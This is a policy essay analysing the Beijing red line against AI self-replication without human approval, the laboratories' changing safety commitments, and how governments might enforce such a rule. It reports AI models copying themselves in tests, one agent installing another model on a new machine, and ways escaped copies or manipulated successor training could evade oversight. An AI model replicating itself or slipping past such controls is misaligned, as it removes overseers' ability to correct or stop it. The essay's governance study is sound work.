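Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI should not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The other four red lines concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators.

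The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, also signed, as did leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI and some UK government officials, but the signatures didn't commit any government.

The rule covers what an AI is able to do, so telling a model not to replicate or training it to refuse would not be enough. On a literal reading, several models that anyone can download already break the rule, since they have copied themselves in tests. A developer could comply by running its AI where it can't finish a copy alone, which is the purpose of a gate on weights or chips. The word "assistance" means that a human also has to do part of the work. A touch on a security key would probably count if the copy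 couldn't go ahead without it.

### Ordinary practice under the wording

AI companies copy their models all the time. In normal training, many copies of the weights run on different hardware, and developers save numerous snapshots along the way, as Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out. A ban on all copying would therefore stop AI development. The Beijing rule applies only to an AI that copies itself, so it matters who makes the copy:

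| Practice | Who makes the copy | Result under the Beijing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup of the weights | Software on a schedule that engineers set | Allowed |
| Automatic scaling, which starts more servers when demand rises | Software within limits that engineers set | Allowed, unless the AI itself runs the software |
| A customer orders a fine-tuned version (one with extra training) | The customer and the developer | Allowed |
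| An agent orders a fine-tuned version of itself | The agent | Forbidden without human approval and help |
| An AI writes much of the code that trains its successor | The developer, with the AI's help | Unclear |
| An agent installs an existing, weaker model | The agent | Apparently allowed |
| A criminal releases an AI worm | The worm, on the criminal's orders | Arguably allowed, if the criminal helps |

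If a company let its AI manage the servers that the AI runs on, a permitted practice would become forbidden, even if the same servers started at the same times as before. The company could have a human approve a maximum number of machines in advance and let the AI work within that limit. The statement leaves open whether such a standing permission is "explicit", but a large company could hardly operate without one.

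Successors are harder to judge. A human decides to start the training run and supplies the chips, so the AI has both human approval and human assistance. But the human may not understand everything the AI contributed, and approving the run wouldn't reveal whether the AI had manipulated it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, says AI systems used inside AI companies may have chances to manipulate how their successors are trained.

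The wording also does not cover the most successful method in Palisade's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on another machine. Qwen is neither an exact copy of Claude nor a new AI system. The red line on cyberattacks might not apply either, because it covers only attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

The rule also needs to specify whose approval counts, or a criminal could approve a worm's copying.

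A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems by forbidding any AI to start any model on a machine that an authorised person hasn't approved for it. The rule would cover the AI's own weights, another developer's model and a successor. Nobody would have to decide whether two systems have "similar" abilities, which would be difficult because, as Barnett notes, standard tests often miss important abilities. But the rule wouldn't cover an agent that moves only its scaffold and rents a model from a company that already runs one.

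### Later calls and the law

The dialogues continued in Venice later in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. A later statement proposed international bodies for emergency preparedness and agreement on what to do if an AI crosses a red line. Futurism found the statement relatively vague about the risks.

A broader campaign began at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

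The call is less specific than the Beijing statement. It suggests several possible red lines but leaves the choice to governments, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) gives "self-replication without oversight" as an example of behaviour a red line could prohibit. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems wouldn't cross the line, rather than face liability only after harm occurs. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, the Secretary-General was still speaking of what "any future agreement" should contain, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

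Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act lists models making copies of themselves among the risks that deserve attention. But recitals explain a law's purpose and don't impose duties of their own, so this one doesn't require human approval before a model copies itself.

### What the laboratories promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason to move to ASL-3 protections. According to the policy's list of changes, version 2.0 replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" on 15 October 2024, seven months after the Beijing meeting. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* mentions the checkpoint but claims that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its safety thresholds later, in version 3.0 in February 2026.

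By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint meant more testing and faster preparation, but didn't automatically trigger stronger protections. Anthropic mentioned autonomous replication only as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention.

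Version 3.0 removed the checkpoint as well. Its thresholds cover four subjects: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps all four and still has no separate threshold for replication. Self-copying by an AI might fall under the sabotage threshold if it greatly raised the odds of a later catastrophe.

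Anthropic explained in 2024 that it had chosen replication as a trigger while it was still working out the threats. It had since concluded that replication at the level it first considered didn't require ASL-3. A reader in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company hadn't explained its reasons. This is fair, because the list of changes gives the company's conclusion without the evidence behind it. The reader also complained that a checkpoint didn't commit the company to any particular action. This is slightly too strong, since reaching the checkpoint did commit Anthropic to further testing.

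Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Version 3.0 did drop another important promise, Anthropic's pledge to stop training beyond a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic now argues that a developer that pauses alone may let the least careful companies set the pace.

According to Live in the Future, OpenAI has also reclassified self-replication as a research topic, so a model's ability to replicate wouldn't by itself prevent its release.

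Even the original threshold was weaker than the Beijing rule, because it set when Anthropic had to strengthen its security but didn't require anyone to approve a copy. The company's security plans are closer to the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic outlined the security-key and second-person check on access to weights that it announced the following May. It also planned to leave fake model weights as bait, which would set off an alarm if an intruder tried to take them. This could catch an AI as well as a human thief, but Anthropic called the plans non-binding.

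Voluntary frameworks can still influence the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits them with providing a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for recent laws in California and New York. But a law that holds companies to their own frameworks can enforce a limit on replication only if the frameworks contain one.

### What enforcement would require

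The scientists in Beijing wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their rules to gain access to global markets. The statement doesn't explain how anyone would check approvals for individual copies.

The law would first have to define a copy. Counting every loaded set of weights would be impractical. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training but only a few to run. If it runs on eight, a cluster of 100,000 could run 12,500 copies. The number in use could change every minute, so a register should instead list the machines allowed to run a model. Each entry could give the model, the owner, the person who approved the machine and the date when permission ends.

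The law would also have to say who can approve an entry. A company's own staff would approve entries quickly, but they would be under pressure to keep customers supplied. A public official would be more independent but might know little about the request. A reasonable compromise would be to let company staff approve ordinary machines within a publicly approved limit, and to require the official's signature to exceed the limit or send weights to another company.

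Inspectors could then compare the register with the machines. Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the possible measures were in 2025. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means that practical use would take significant effort, and "low" means there isn't a working prototype.

| What enforcement needs | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where chips go | Records from manufacturers and distributors | High |
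| Knowing where chips are now | Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Fewer places to inspect | Moving AI chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Checking the register | Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Watching between inspections | Resident inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras | High |
| Stopping unapproved work | Controls at the data centre, such as a switch that turns chips off | High |
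| Stopping unapproved work | Controls built into the chips | Low |
| Covering home computers | Limits on sales, and monitoring of some hardware | Low |

Most of the measures rated high deal with buildings and equipment. An inspector can count processors and check their serial numbers against the register, but will find it much harder to tell which model each one is running, so a copy on an approved machine could easily go unnoticed.

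Inspectors would also struggle to prove that an unregistered copy didn't exist. Barnett describes verified deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. Even if a developer kept tamper-proof records throughout training, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider.

Barnett's plan mostly avoids this problem. It would limit large training runs and let people keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult. A rule against unapproved copying would need such monitoring from the start, because running a copy takes fewer chips than training a model.

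Cloud companies would need separate duties, since an agent can rent a machine without breaking into anything. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks for cloud computing, online financial services and freelancing websites. An agent might use these to get a machine, the money to pay for it or a person willing to help. A cloud company could also refuse to run a registered model on a machine that wasn't on the list. But to apply that rule to every customer, it would have to examine what they run, and many would object.

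Governments would also need a plan for copies that escaped despite the rules. Investigators might trace a copy through its internet address, but Barnett and colleagues warn that finding every copy could be effectively impossible. If copies had spread to personal computers, one last resort the researchers suggest studying is shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

### Models that anyone can download

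Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer shared the weights with only a small group, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

The human decision therefore has to come before the release. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting open releases, but a government would still have to decide which models to restrict. One option is to test whether a model can replicate when it has a good scaffold. The test would also have to cover versions that have been trained further, because users can modify the weights after release. Barnett treats a model as catastrophically dangerous if modifying it could make it so.

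The ability to replicate would be a poor reason on its own to ban a model's release. Some of the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are small, and people can already download them, so banning a similar model would achieve little. A government could ban only models that replicate much better than those already available, especially against defended networks. But each new release would raise the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could still lead to a very capable replicator. A fixed limit would prevent this, but it would also block models whose other uses are harmless.

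Developers could still offer a restricted model over a network, as Shevlane prefers. That would be enough for many users, but not for researchers who want to study the weights or anyone who needs a working copy in case the developer withdraws the model. The Beijing signatories wanted to stop the spread of the most dangerous technologies while keeping the benefits of AI widely available, but they didn't say which open releases they would allow.

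### Cost and control

The main argument for the rule is that rival governments could accept it. Each may hope to benefit from a more powerful AI, but neither gains from one that spreads without anyone's permission. The list of signatories in Beijing suggests that at least some experts on both sides agree. Companies would also lose less under the rule than under a halt to AI development, because they could go on training and selling models if humans approved the machines.

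Barnett thinks governments will accept lasting restraint only if they can check that their rivals are complying. He cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But he doubts that today's leaders would accept similar inspections for AI, particularly at military data centres. A country that expected new limits might stockpile chips before they took effect.

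The strongest objections are about power. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI, but reply that limited oversight now could prevent more intrusive measures later. Their reply is a good reason to start with the least intrusive measures, but it doesn't show that a government would stop there. Barnett says that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government that had a system for preventing unapproved copies could also use it to shut down a company it disliked.

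The 2025 list of possible measures also includes tracking where important researchers are and who employs them. This tracking is part of plans for a complete halt, and a rule against unapproved copying wouldn't require it. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, so their plans go well beyond the Beijing rule on copying.

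Tighter control of chips could harm open research even if governments did not regulate researchers directly. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power over the internet instead. This would make chips easier to track, but a university laboratory would depend on a few large cloud companies, some of which develop competing models. These companies could raise prices or refuse a project. Exempting small groups of chips would help the laboratory, but, as with chip licences, an AI could use the exemption too.

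Large AI companies might also gain control of the approval system. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, but they might instead support rules that only they could afford to follow. Anthropic says that regulators should avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. Favouritism would be easier to challenge if the reasons for each refusal were public and applicants could appeal quickly to a court.

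A single international authority would be an attractive target for a government, a criminal or an AI, because whoever coerced its staff could approve copies anywhere. If approval needed signatures from several countries, an attacker would have to coerce more people. But if the United States and China each had a veto, either could stop the other from opening a data centre.

Each country could instead approve machines on its own territory and let foreign inspectors check the register. No government could then switch off another's computers, and corruption in one approval office wouldn't affect the others. This resembles nuclear arms control, where each side keeps its own weapons and lets the other count them. But model weights are much easier to hide than missiles, because those of a leading open model take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable disk.
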